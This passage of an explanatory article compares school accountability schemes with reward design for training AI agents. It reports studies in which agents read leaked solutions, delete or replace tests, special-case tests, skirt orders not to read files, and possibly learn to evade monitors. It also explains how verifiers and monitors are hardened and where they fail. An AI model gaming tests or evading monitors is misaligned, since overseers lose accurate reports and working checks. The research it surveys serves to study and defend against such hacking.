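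Texas also let schools exempt some students, and Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, found a "moderate degree of strategic behavior" in how schools used the exemptions. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that higher-performing Texas schools seeking a better rating mainly found ways to exempt low scorers. The consequences may have been lasting, since those students later earned less and were less likely to have finished college.

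A school can gain by excluding weak students if the formula leaves absent students out of the average. The Kenyan prize formula penalized absence, which brought more students to the exam. For a coding agent, the closest counterpart to excluding a weak student is deleting a test that its program fails. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of how agents can earn full marks without completing a task.

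### How often AI agents tamper or use leaked answers

Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from its traces, but researchers who study AI agents can plant opportunities to cheat and record which agents take them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with 21 text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave models access to files that contained, for example, a puzzle's solution or code with an exploitable bug, and a program recorded whenever a model used one of these planted shortcuts. Across 12 models, the average rate of shortcut use was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited planted bugs in 35% of runs but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 4%.

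Most models hacked more often when the game was harder, just as teachers in Chicago cheated more often in low-scoring classes. But raising the stakes by telling the models they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under this pressure. This does not show how a larger training reward would affect hacking, because the threat was only part of the prompt.

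Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the idea to 89 realistic computing tasks. They left each task's reference solution and tests in a folder the agent could open, and monitored access to them. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%.

These figures probably overstate deliberate cheating. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they reproduce only describes the folder's contents. An agent that looks through its working folder may not be breaking a rule if it wasn't told to stay out. In one case, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it.

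When the prompt told agents to avoid unintended ways of solving the task, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 15.9%, while Gemini's rose to 59.8%. A direct order not to read the folder reduced Sol's rate to zero and Gemini's to 16.3%. Given the same order, another model, GLM-5.2, reasoned that it could still run the files as long as it did not read them.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses tests that contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions, for instance by writing special cases for the tests. Roth and colleagues ran four recent models on 100 of the benchmark's tasks, and all four hacked between 78% and 100% of them. But because the tests and instructions conflict, a model may reasonably treat the tests as the better guide to what the user wants, much as a programmer might assume that the written description was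 out of date.

The same four models hacked at most 2% of tasks on EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often when Roth and colleagues planted solutions, but least often on ImpossibleBench. So no single rate can describe how likely a model is to cheat.

### Passes that agents did not earn

Tests with planted opportunities to cheat don't show how much cheating affects ordinary benchmark scores. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs that had already passed tasks on five existing benchmarks. Language models read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had earned the pass. To count a pass as a violation, they needed evidence that the agent had knowingly used a specific shortcut and had affected its grade or tried to. Without that evidence, they could attribute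 an undeserved pass to a weak test.

The rates on SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, changed dramatically between models:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many of the violations came from agents looking up the finished solution, which the benchmark had left in the project's version history. On Terminal Bench, which offered fewer such opportunities, GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate was only 13%.

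The rise suggests that newer models became better at finding leaked answers, and the fall shows that more capable models don't necessarily use them. But the runs differed in settings such as internet access, so they don't isolate the effect of the model. A task also counted as a violation if the model cheated in any of several passing attempts. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes that task from the comparison. This last effect was small for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had still cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

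The automated judgments seem fairly reliable, though the check was small. Two of the researchers independently labeled 39 runs and agreed on the exact category for 31. The automated judgments matched theirs in all 31.

### Keeping tests out of reach

A common safeguard is to have someone outside the school mark the exam, because teachers and schools benefit from good results and so have a reason to mark generously. Sievertsen (2022), in *Assessments in Education*, cites a Swedish study that found more grade inflation in municipalities where schools competed more for students. But outside marking protects an exam only after it leaves the school. In Chicago, teachers had a chance to change the answer sheets before the central office received them.

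Zeng and colleagues addressed both parts of this problem for AI agents. They first moved the verifier to a separate computing environment, where the agent could not edit it, and copied over only the files needed for grading. An agent could still tamper with those files, so the researchers had two AI models take turns. One, the hacker, tried to earn the reward without doing the task. The other, the fixer, changed the verifier or the list of copied files to block the attack, and then the hacker attacked the repaired version.

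A repair can also block honest solutions, so the researchers accepted one only if known good solutions still passed, a model starting from scratch could still solve the task, and a reviewer found that the repair kept the task's requirements.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, made the repairs on Terminal Bench, and stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks. The attackers were told to cheat, so the table shows how often cheating was possible, not how often agents would choose it. Each cell gives the success rate before and after the repairs on 102 tasks.

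| Model | Cheating without the verifier's code | Cheating with the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Weaker models can thus make tests much harder for stronger models to exploit, with little loss to honest work. But attackers who could read the verifier's code still succeeded in 40–63% of attempts, which is a serious weakness. Keeping the code secret helps, though it may help less in a long training run, where rewards can gradually steer a policy towards gaps in code it has never seen.

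Repeating the contest was important. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks and made one repair, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attacks when it had access to the code. Skipping the checks on that repair blocked more attacks but lowered the share of honest attempts that passed from 93.8% to 83.0%.

Luo and colleagues also found that blocking one known exploit is not enough. After one repair, the recorded exploit no longer worked, but an agent could reach the same solution by another route. They therefore ran new attempts after each repair and judged those as well. None of the attempts on the final versions reached the hidden information.

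### Penalizing hacks or discarding them

When developers can't close every gap, they can use a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected hacks during training. They can then penalize flagged attempts or exclude them from the update.

One experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model, to solve programming problems in a setting with a deliberate flaw that let it replace the real tests with its own. Before training, the model exploited this flaw or tried to in about 0.1% of attempts. After 200 training steps without a monitor, it exploited the flaw in 79% of attempts.

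With a perfect monitor, both remedies worked. Hacking stayed at about zero with penalties and 0.9% with screening, and the model solved slightly more problems than one trained without the flaw. With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented hacking more reliably but harmed coding ability more, because they also punished honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flagged. One monitor, a language model, classified only about half of attempts correctly but caught 85–95% of the hacks. Hacking still became dominant in two of the three runs that used it for screening, while penalties based on it gave some protection. The exact rates are uncertain because each setup had only three runs and the results differed widely between them.

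Screening is weaker because it never makes hacking less likely. Hacks that the monitor catches are discarded, and those it misses earn the full reward. If a school district cancels a cheating class's scores, the teacher loses a bonus that honest work might have earned, and the prospect of that loss can deter cheating. A model faces no such loss when an attempt is discarded, because the update proceeds as if the attempt had never happened.

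Penalties can also be too small. In the Qwen experiment, a properly formatted answer earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned another 3. The penalty for a flagged hack was also 3. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, the average reward for hacking was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than the 0.5 points for an honest attempt that failed. Hacking spread in one run with these settings. To remove the advantage over honest failure, the penalty multiplied by the detection rate has to exceed the reward for passing. Here that would require a penalty above 3.33, or above 6 if the monitor caught only half the hacks. Raising the penalty also makes each false accusation more damaging.

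### When detection leads to concealment

Jacob and Levitt wrote in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* that a preliminary analysis suggested less cheating in Chicago in 2003, the year after the retests. The firings may have deterred teachers. But the district had also publicized the method, so teachers could have learned to avoid the patterns it used to detect cheating. In the simulations, cheating was harder to detect when the altered answers were scattered at random, except in extreme cases.

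A retest of randomly chosen classes would help distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't depend on recognizing how a teacher cheated. Students have to know the material to do well on it. More generally, a check is more likely to deter cheating when the only practical way to pass it is to do the work. If a check relies on signs that people can remove while still cheating, it also rewards them for hiding what they did.

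A model can learn to hide its hacks without planning to deceive. If a monitor misses hacks with long explanations, for example, those hacks keep their reward and training makes them more common. In the Qwen runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start of training to the end. In one of these runs, answers became unusually long, and the language-model monitor was less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to show that training taught the model to evade its monitor, but evasion would produce this pattern.

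Teachers can also respond to a warning before they have cheated, whereas a training penalty affects a model only through attempts it has made. Prompts can warn a model in advance, but the results with planted solutions show that some models ignore such warnings. Closing a gap in the verifier is safer than penalizing models for exploiting it, because hiding a hack doesn't increase a model's reward if the hack earns nothing.

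Penalizing hacks may also discourage agents from admitting them. Claude Opus 5 admitted that it had read the reference solution, which let the user decide whether to accept the work. If a monitor relied on such admissions to identify hacks, penalizing the hacks it found would favor attempts that used the solution without admitting it. A developer who wants agents to report shortcuts therefore needs a way to detect unreported ones, and should penalize those more heavily.

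## How a score is turned into a reward

The formula that turns test scores into pay can misdirect teachers even when nobody tampers with the test. Suppose three students are on course to score 30, 48 and 80, and their teacher has time to raise one of them by 5 points. If the bonus depends on the class average, helping any of the three increases it by the same amount. If the bonus pays for each student who scores at least 50, only helping the student on 48 increases it. Threshold schemes are popular partly because they are easy to explain and need only one test a year.

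### Students near the pass mark

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied two reforms in Chicago that made the number of students reaching a set score important. One was the district's own 1996 reform, after which cheating increased. The other was the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which the city introduced in 2002. After each reform, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among middle-scoring students, but not among the weakest.

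The required score also varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers gave more attention to students near whatever score was required. The reforms were not assigned at random, so other changes in the schools may have contributed to the results. But a general improvement in teaching should have helped the weakest students too.

Moving the mark changes which students count but doesn't solve the problem. Setting performance targets for teachers creates a similar difficulty. Neal points out that a low target can pay teachers for little more than they would have done anyway. If the target is too high, some teachers will keep their effort low and treat the bonus as a lottery.

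### Pay for percentile

Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed a formula with no fixed mark. It has four steps:

1. Group each student with others who started the year at the same level, in comparable classes.
2. Give everyone the same test at the end of the year and rank the students within each group.
3. Give each student a percentile score, which is the share of the group that the student matched or beat.
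4. Add up the scores of each teacher's students and pay a bonus proportional to the total.

A student who finishes ahead of 70% of students at a similar level adds 0.70 to the teacher's total, whether that student is weak or strong, so helping any student can raise the bonus. Because only the order of the scores matters, the school system can use a completely new test every year, as Neal recommends for tests that determine pay.

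Barlevy and Neal proved that, under certain conditions, this formula leads teachers to put in the best amount of effort for society. That is the point at which one more unit of teaching would be as much of a burden to the teacher as it is worth to the students. The proof starts with a contest between two teachers with similar students. A teacher wins a prize for each student who outscores the matching student in the other class:

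prize = R ÷ h

Here R is the value to society of one more unit of teaching for one student, and h is how much that unit raises the chance of winning when both teachers work equally hard. If the unit is worth $10 and raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the prize should be $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200. The extra unit then earns the teacher 0.05 × $200 = $10 on average, which equals its value to society. With many opponents, the prize is split evenly among the contests, so the bonus depends on the share the teacher wins, which is the student's percentile score.

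The result depends on fair contests. If classmates affect how much a student learns, the competing classes also need the same mix of students, and their teachers should have similar experience and resources. If teachers privately know that they are better or worse than their rivals, all of them will put in less than the optimal effort, although a larger prize may partly correct this.

Luck must also play a large enough part. If luck barely mattered, a little extra effort would nearly guarantee a win, so h would be large and the prize small. A teacher might then do better by giving up the prize and making little effort. The school system also has to know h. Barlevy and Neal suggest estimating it by giving randomly chosen students a few extra lessons and measuring how much more often they beat similar students.

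Even if all these conditions hold, the formula does not prevent cheating or reward qualities the test does not measure, such as curiosity.

### Three ways to rank teachers in China

Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2019), in *Pay by Design*, compared pay for percentile with two simpler measures in 216 rural primary schools in western China. They randomly assigned 52 schools to a comparison group and the rest to one of three schemes for sixth-grade mathematics teachers. Each scheme ranked the teachers against each other and paid more for every step up the ranking, so only the measure behind the ranking differed:

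- Levels: the class's average score at the end of the year.
- Gains: the class's average improvement since the previous year's test.
- Percentile: the average rank of the teacher's students among students who had started at the same level.

This scheme based the bonus on the teacher's rank, which differs slightly from Barlevy and Neal's scheme, where the bonus is proportional to the students' percentile scores. The top-ranked teachers earned a bonus of about one month's salary in half of the schools with bonuses and two months' salary in the others.

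In a preliminary 2015 version of their paper, Loyalka and colleagues estimated that percentile pay raised scores by 0.148 SD. That was 0.147 SD more than pay for gains, which therefore had almost no effect. It was only 0.064 SD more than pay for levels, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.29). In the 2016 version, they report that percentile pay significantly outperformed both alternatives in tests that compare the whole distribution of scores, not just the averages. Percentile pay was clearly better than pay for gains in this trial, and probably better than pay for levels.

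Percentile pay also helped weak, middling and strong students within a class by similar amounts, between 0.12 and 0.19 SD. Teachers under this scheme covered more advanced material, and their students did better on hard questions. Loyalka and colleagues report that under the other two schemes, teachers concentrated on the students whose scores they thought they could raise the most. Averaging scores encourages this because every point counts the same, however hard it is for a student to gain. Under percentile pay, a student who is slow to gain points is compared only with students who started at the same level.

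Doubling the reward had no significant effect on scores. In this trial, the formula seems to have mattered more than the amount of money. The 2015 version found a larger effect of percentile pay where rewards were larger, but the trial was too small to test that combination reliably.

### Several pass marks in Tanzania

A threshold scheme with more thresholds can reach more students. Mbiti, Romero and Schipper tested this in 180 Tanzanian public schools (*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*). They randomly assigned 60 schools to a scheme called Levels, 60 to pay for percentile and 60 to a comparison group. Levels in Tanzania meant a set of pass marks, not a class average as it did in China. Both schemes covered grades 1 to 3 for two years and had the same budget, about $3 per student a year. The average bonus was about 3.5% of a teacher's annual pay.

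Levels paid teachers for each skill that a student mastered. In Kiswahili, the national language, first-graders could earn their teacher money by reading letters, words and sentences. In mathematics, the skills ran from counting up to multiplication and division in third grade. Each skill had a fixed budget, divided by the number of students who passed:

payment per pass = budget for the skill ÷ number of passes.

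With a budget of $1,000 for addition, each pass was worth $4 if 250 students passed and $10 if only 100 did. Harder skills paid more per pass because fewer students passed them. In the first year, a teacher earned $0.33 for a third-grader who could add and $1.74 for one who could multiply.

In the percentile schools, a student in the top 1% of a group earned the teacher 99 points, worth $1.77, in each subject. A middling student earned the teacher $0.89, and one in the bottom 1% earned nothing. Students who missed the final test ranked at the bottom of their group, so teachers gained nothing by keeping weak students away.

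Mbiti and colleagues gave two tests with very similar content. The first determined the bonuses, and a sample of students took the second as an audit. The table shows the combined effects on mathematics and Kiswahili, in standard deviations (SD), compared with schools without bonuses.

| Scheme and year | Rewarded test | Unrewarded test |
|---|---|---|
| Levels, year 1 | 0.17 | 0.057 |
| Percentile, year 1 | 0.059 | −0.027 |
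| Levels, year 2 | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| Percentile, year 2 | 0.13 | 0.041 |

In the second year, Levels and percentile pay both clearly raised scores on the rewarded test, but only Levels had a statistically significant effect on the unrewarded one. The difference between the two schemes that year could be due to chance, especially on the unrewarded test (p = 0.27). The evidence therefore shows that Levels did at least as well as percentile pay, but it doesn't establish that Levels did better.

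Mbiti and colleagues attribute the smaller effects on the unrewarded test to students trying less hard on it. The share of students who took the rewarded test was also higher in bonus schools, by 5 percentage points under Levels and 3 under percentile pay, which makes the estimated effects on that test less certain.

Teachers in the Levels schools did not neglect the weakest students. In the second year, students at all starting levels made similar gains, and scores did not bunch just above the pass marks. The share of students who had to repeat a grade was 3.3 percentage points lower than the comparison schools' 14%. This result is very different from Chicago's, but the two studies differ in much more than the number of thresholds.

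Levels was also cheaper, at $7.23 per student a year. Percentile pay would cost $8.73 in the long run because first-graders would need an extra test at the start of the year. The gain per $100 on the rewarded test was 3.04 SD for Levels and 1.48 SD for percentile pay. On the unrewarded test, the gains were about 1.3 and 0.5 SD, so Levels keeps its advantage but both schemes look much less cost-effective.

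### Why the simpler scheme kept up

Mbiti and colleagues had simulated both schemes beforehand, and percentile pay did better in the simulation, which assumed that teachers could work out how best to respond to either scheme. In practice, under Levels, a teacher knew exactly what to do next, such as getting a child from reading words to reading sentences. Under percentile pay, a teacher could not know how much improvement would be enough, because that depended on students in other schools across the country.

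Misunderstanding the rules does not seem to explain the result. Staff explained percentile pay by comparing it to separate races for fast and slow runners, and more than 90% of the teachers correctly answered a question about how it worked. But teachers had more trouble predicting their bonuses. Those under percentile pay expected bonuses 18% smaller than those under Levels did, although the budgets were equal. Both groups expected about twice what they received.

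Teachers' experience with bonuses may also have mattered. In schools where at least half the teachers had taken part in an earlier bonus trial with a single pass mark, percentile pay raised rewarded scores by 0.17 SD in both years. In the other schools, the estimate was −0.03 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second. The levels scheme also worked better at first in these more experienced schools, but its estimated first-year effect was 0.12 SD even in the less experienced ones. Teachers may need time to learn how to respond to a scheme without fixed targets, or to trust that they will be paid. A longer trial might therefore have narrowed the gap between the two schemes.

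Missing information about students' starting points is a less convincing explanation. First-graders had no earlier scores, so the researchers grouped them by their school's past results, which made those contests less fair. But leaving out first grade didn't change the results much.

The Chinese and Tanzanian results are compatible because the two experiments compared percentile pay with different alternatives. All the Chinese teachers competed for rank, and percentile pay made that competition fairer. In Tanzania, the alternative was a list of clear targets, spread widely enough for most students to have one within reach. Such a list suits the early grades, where the important skills are few and come in a natural order, but it would be harder to write for a subject like history. Over a longer period, fixed targets would also make it easier for teachers to prepare students for the test instead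 of teaching the subject.

### When a better formula is not enough

*Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2018) tested percentile pay in Uganda. Schools there are criticized when students do badly in the primary leaving exam, so teachers often encourage weak students to drop out before taking it. This is like scoring teachers against a pass mark and letting them remove weak students before the test. Percentile pay gave sixth-grade teachers a reason to keep every student.

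The bonuses raised attendance two school years later from 56% to 60%, Gilligan and colleagues report. The improvement came from schools with textbooks, where attendance rose from 57% to 64%. In schools without books, the bonuses had little effect on attendance or achievement, even though teachers reported just as much extra effort. Across all the schools, according to Mbiti and colleagues, the effect on test scores was only 0.01 SD. In schools with books, it was 0.11 SD on the questions suited to the students' grade, and the gains in mathematics went to students who were already prepared for sixth-grade texts. Even when a formula gives every student equal weight, the weakest may not benefit if their teacher has no suitable materials for them.

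*Teacher Performance-Based Incentives and Learning Inequality* (Filmer, Habyarimana and Sabarwal, 2025) reports a trial in Tanzanian secondary schools in which teachers could earn bonuses for two years. The average gains were modest but lasting. They were concentrated in schools that had started out with better results, so the bonuses may have widened the gap between schools. Even if bonuses help weak and strong students within a class equally, they may not help all schools equally.

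### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

The formula matters in RLVR too. GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Its usual version also divides by the spread of rewards in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and only one passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331 = +2.65, and each failed one has (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331 = −0.38.

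| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Like percentile pay, which compares weak students only with other weak students, this method adjusts for the starting point. A success counts for much more on a task the model usually fails than on one it usually solves, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance how hard each task is. The contests are also fair, because every attempt comes from the same model and starts from the same prompt.

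The resemblance is weaker when rewards can take more than two values. A percentile depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching part of the scale does not change it. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not affect GRPO's updates, but changing the relative distances between rewards does. Barlevy and Neal's proof does not apply to GRPO either, because it concerns teachers who weigh the prize against the burden of working harder.

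GRPO also behaves like a pass mark, because tasks that are far too hard or far too easy produce no training signal. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 92% of the time. With 32 attempts, the chance of no success is still 72%. Larger groups help, but they need a lot of computing power.

A teacher who neglects a weak student has decided that the extra work won't earn a bonus. GRPO involves no such decision. The model attempts a task it always fails as often as any other, but the advantages are zero because every attempt fails. Training on other tasks changes the same model, so it may later succeed at that task. A neglected student may benefit much less from a lesson given to someone else.

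Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the extra weight of tasks with middling success rates but does not remove it. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 for a task with one success and 8 for a task with four. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. The usual version therefore gives hard and easy tasks more relative weight than they would have without the division, as long as at least one attempt differs from the rest.

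### Choosing tasks the model can learn from

Developers can avoid wasting computing power on zero-signal groups by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Ye and colleagues filtered their coding tasks this way before training. But a task's difficulty changes as the model improves, so a list chosen at the start goes out of date.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) select tasks during training. They drop every group in which all attempts pass or all fail, and sample new tasks until the batch is full. When they added this step, the last of several changes to GRPO, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any one change, although the size of each gain may depend on the order in which they added the changes.

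This kind of selection is closer to what happened in Chicago, because here the developer chooses to leave some tasks out. It makes sense if the goal is to learn as much as possible from each hour of computing. But if the hardest tasks matter most, the developer needs another way to train the model on them, such as the stronger model's solutions that Cai and colleagues used.

Another approach is to learn from the groups that GRPO ignores, in which every answer has the same result. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones in these groups too, adjusting the size of the reward or penalty at each step of an answer according to how uncertain the model was there. Across six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was up to 8.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and the method also did better than those that drop such groups. When every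 answer in a group is wrong, however, the penalty can only make those answers less likely and gives no information about what a correct one would look like.

### Partial credit

Partial credit can separate attempts that would all fail a single pass mark. If a program has to pass ten tests, the developer can reward the share it passes. Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 was trained this way on programming contests. An attempt that passes four tests then ranks above one that passes two, so the group produces a training signal even though neither program works. This resembles the Levels scheme in Tanzania, with each test as a separate threshold.

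Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward in *SWE-RL*, which trained a model to fix bugs in real software. One version gave credit according to how closely the model's change resembled the human programmers' change, and the other gave credit only for an exact match. The model trained with partial credit fixed more bugs. This is unsurprising, since exact matches are rare and rewarding only those would have left little difference between the scores in most groups of attempts.

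A partial score may not measure progress. The skills in the Tanzanian scheme came in a natural order, so a child who could read words was closer to reading sentences. Software tests often lack such an order. Suppose a program must decide whether a number is prime, and six of the ten tests use numbers that are not. A program that always answers "no" scores 0.6, while a nearly finished one that crashes because of a typo scores zero, so training would favor the useless program. The developers of DeepCoder, a coding model released in 2025, gave no partial credit because they were concerned that the model would learn to print the answers to known tests or to pass only the simple ones. They did not publish a comparison with partial credit.

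Dividing by the standard deviation makes this problem worse. If seven attempts pass two tests out of ten and one passes three, the advantages are again −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if one attempt had solved the whole task and the others had failed every test. One extra passed test can therefore influence the model as much as a complete solution. Without the division, the advantages in the first case would be a tenth of those in the second.

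Developers can also borrow from the Tanzanian formula by giving more credit for tests that few attempts pass. Tests that every attempt passes already have no effect in GRPO, because they raise every reward by the same amount. Giving more weight to rarely passed tests would also reduce the influence of easy ones. Some tests may be rarely passed because they are faulty, so developers would need to check them before giving them extra weight.

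## Noisy measures and shared rewards

Even a formula that treats every student equally can pay teachers for things they didn't do. A class may score well because it had a good day, and a school-wide bonus may reward a teacher for colleagues' work. An AI agent's reward can also fail to reflect what the agent did, when a verifier makes mistakes or when a single reward for the final result covers hundreds of steps.

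### How much a teacher's score changes from year to year

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributed to students' test results. Statisticians predict each student's score, usually from earlier scores and background, then average the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a class is predicted to average 60 points and averages 63, the teacher's value-added score is 3 points.

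Part of that difference is luck. If chance typically moves one student's score by 10 points, it will still move the average of a class of 25 by about 10 ÷ √25 = 2 points.

*The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) measured this instability among mathematics teachers in five large Florida districts. The correlation between a teacher's scores in successive years was about 0.2–0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3–0.7 in middle schools, where teachers usually have more students. Luck in individual students' scores accounted for 30–60% of the variation in teachers' scores. Of the rest, lasting differences between teachers made up about half in elementary schools and 70% in middle schools. The remainder changed from year to year, perhaps because of a disruptive student, a test that happened to suit the lessons or a real change in the teaching.

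McCaffrey and colleagues calculated how teachers' rankings would change from one year to the next, given such correlations. The table shows the results for teachers who started in the bottom fifth.

| Position the next year | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 32% | 56% |
| Second fifth | 24% | 26% |
| Middle fifth | 19% | 12% |
| Fourth fifth | 15% | 5% |
| Top fifth | 10% | 1% |

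Actual teacher rankings can be just as unstable. In a San Diego study that McCaffrey and colleagues cite, 30% of teachers in the bottom fifth stayed there the next year and 31% moved into the top two fifths.

Averaging several years helps. With a correlation of 0.3, about 30% of the variance in one year's scores is lasting, and averaging *n* years divides the other 70% by *n*:

lasting share = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/n).

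The share rises to 46% with two years of data and 56% with three. But only a third of a teacher's improvement this year shows up in this year's three-year average. Stable scores can also be unfair. Raw class averages would be very stable, because schools tend to give the same teachers similar students every year.

Noise may have weakened a scheme in Houston that paid individual teachers for ranking high on value-added. A teacher who just misses an award one year has good reason to work harder the next, so gains should be largest near the cutoffs. Brehm, Imberman and Lovenheim (2017), in *Achievement Effects of Individual Performance Incentives in a Teacher Merit Pay Tournament*, found no such pattern. They think this was probably because the scores were too noisy for teachers to tell how close they were to an award.

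### How much weight a noisy measure deserves

Some bonuses motivate just as strongly when the measure is noisy. If a teacher earns $100 for each point of the class average, five extra points are worth $500 on average, however much luck adds or subtracts. But many people dislike uncertain pay, so an employer who relies on a noisy measure has to offer more money to make the job equally attractive.

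Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, used the multitask model to calculate how much weight a measure should get. Their agent is an AI laboratory deciding how much to invest in improving its score on a benchmark. With a single measure, the best weight is

v = xw ÷ (x + rs).

- *v* is the weight that the benchmark's designer gives the measure.
- *w* is the value to society of one more unit of performance.
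- *x* is improvability, the amount by which performance rises for each unit of weight. It is large when effort is productive and cheap.
- *r* is the laboratory's aversion to risk.
- *s* is the variance of the noise in the score.

The formula gives the weight *v* that maximizes the benefit to society minus two costs. A weight of *v* raises performance by *xv*, which is worth *wxv* to society. The effort costs *xv*²/2, and the laboratory's dislike of risk adds a cost of *rsv*²/2.

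If *x* and *w* are both 1 and there is no noise, the best weight is 1. It falls to 0.5 when *rs* = 1 and to 0.25 when *rs* = 3. The best weight is higher for a measure that is easier to improve. With *x* = 4 and *rs* = 1, it is 0.8.

To estimate the noise in real benchmark questions, Haupt and colleagues compared eight training runs of a small model that differed only in their random starting conditions. After they adjusted for difficulty, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, was about three times as noisy as MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Other things equal, HellaSwag should therefore count for less. The model had only 410 million parameters, so the comparison may not hold for much larger models.

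The formula also assumes someone who dislikes uncertain pay, as a teacher might. A model in training doesn't turn down a risky reward or need extra reward to accept one, so *r* is zero and *v* = *w*, however noisy the measure is. Noise still makes training less efficient, because each update reflects less accurately which actions worked.

### A bonus shared by a whole school

From 2007 to 2010, New York City offered bonuses to schools with many poor or low-scoring students. A school that met its annual target received $3,000 for each unionized staff member, or about $180,000 for a typical school with 60 teachers. A school that fell short but reached at least 75% of its target received half as much. For *Teacher Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer (2011) randomly chose which of 396 eligible schools to invite. The program cost about $75 million.

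Schools could divide the money however they chose, except by seniority. They could have rewarded only their most effective teachers, but more than 80% of schools gave the same amount to at least 85% of their teaching staff.

The bonuses did not raise scores or improve teachers' attendance. In elementary schools, the estimated yearly effects were −0.018 SD in mathematics and −0.014 SD in reading, both indistinguishable from zero. In middle schools, they were −0.046 and −0.030 SD, both statistically significant.

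In a shared scheme, a teacher can free-ride, leaving the extra work to colleagues and still collecting the bonus. Even a teacher who doesn't mean to free-ride gains less from extra work. Suppose every teacher earns $100 for each point the school's average score rises. A teacher who raises one class's average by five points earns $500 if it is the school's only class, but about $31 if it is one of 16 classes of equal size.

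Goodman and Turner (2012), in *The Design of Teacher Incentive Pay and Educational Outcomes*, looked for this effect in the New York data. The schools averaged about 55 teachers, of whom only 16 taught students whose tests counted. In the quarter of schools with the fewest such teachers (at most about ten in an elementary school and five in a middle school), the bonus raised math scores by 0.08 SD in the first year. The second-year estimate was also positive but could have been due to chance. Results were also better in schools where teachers had reported working closely together before the program began.

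This evidence is only suggestive, because school size and teamwork were not randomly assigned. Group bonuses worked in Andhra Pradesh, where schools in the trial averaged about three teachers. But Fryer cites a scheme in Israel that apparently raised results in schools with about 80 teachers, although the study of it was not an experiment.

Fryer thinks complexity better explains New York's failure. A school's score combined attendance, surveys, test results and students' progress, mostly measured against other schools. In one example, an elementary school near the bottom of the city's ranking needed 17.5 more points. Rising from about the 10th to the 30th percentile in the city, and from the 25th to the 75th among similar schools, would earn it 12 points if it did so in progress, 5 in test results and 1 in attendance. It would need all three improvements to reach its target, and a teacher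 could hardly predict whether it would succeed.

Teachers' answers to a survey also counted towards the school's score, but teachers in the bonus schools were no more likely to return it than teachers in schools without the bonus. Filling in a survey takes no teaching skill, so not knowing how to raise achievement can't explain this. Free-riding could explain it, since one teacher's survey barely affects the score, but so could teachers not understanding how the score was calculated.

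### How a teacher's share mattered in Houston

Houston's high schools paid bonuses to smaller groups. Starting in 2007–08, all the teachers of a given subject and grade at a school earned an award if their students' value-added ranked in the top half of the district, and a larger award if it ranked in the top quarter. By 2009–10, the maximum award was $7,700.

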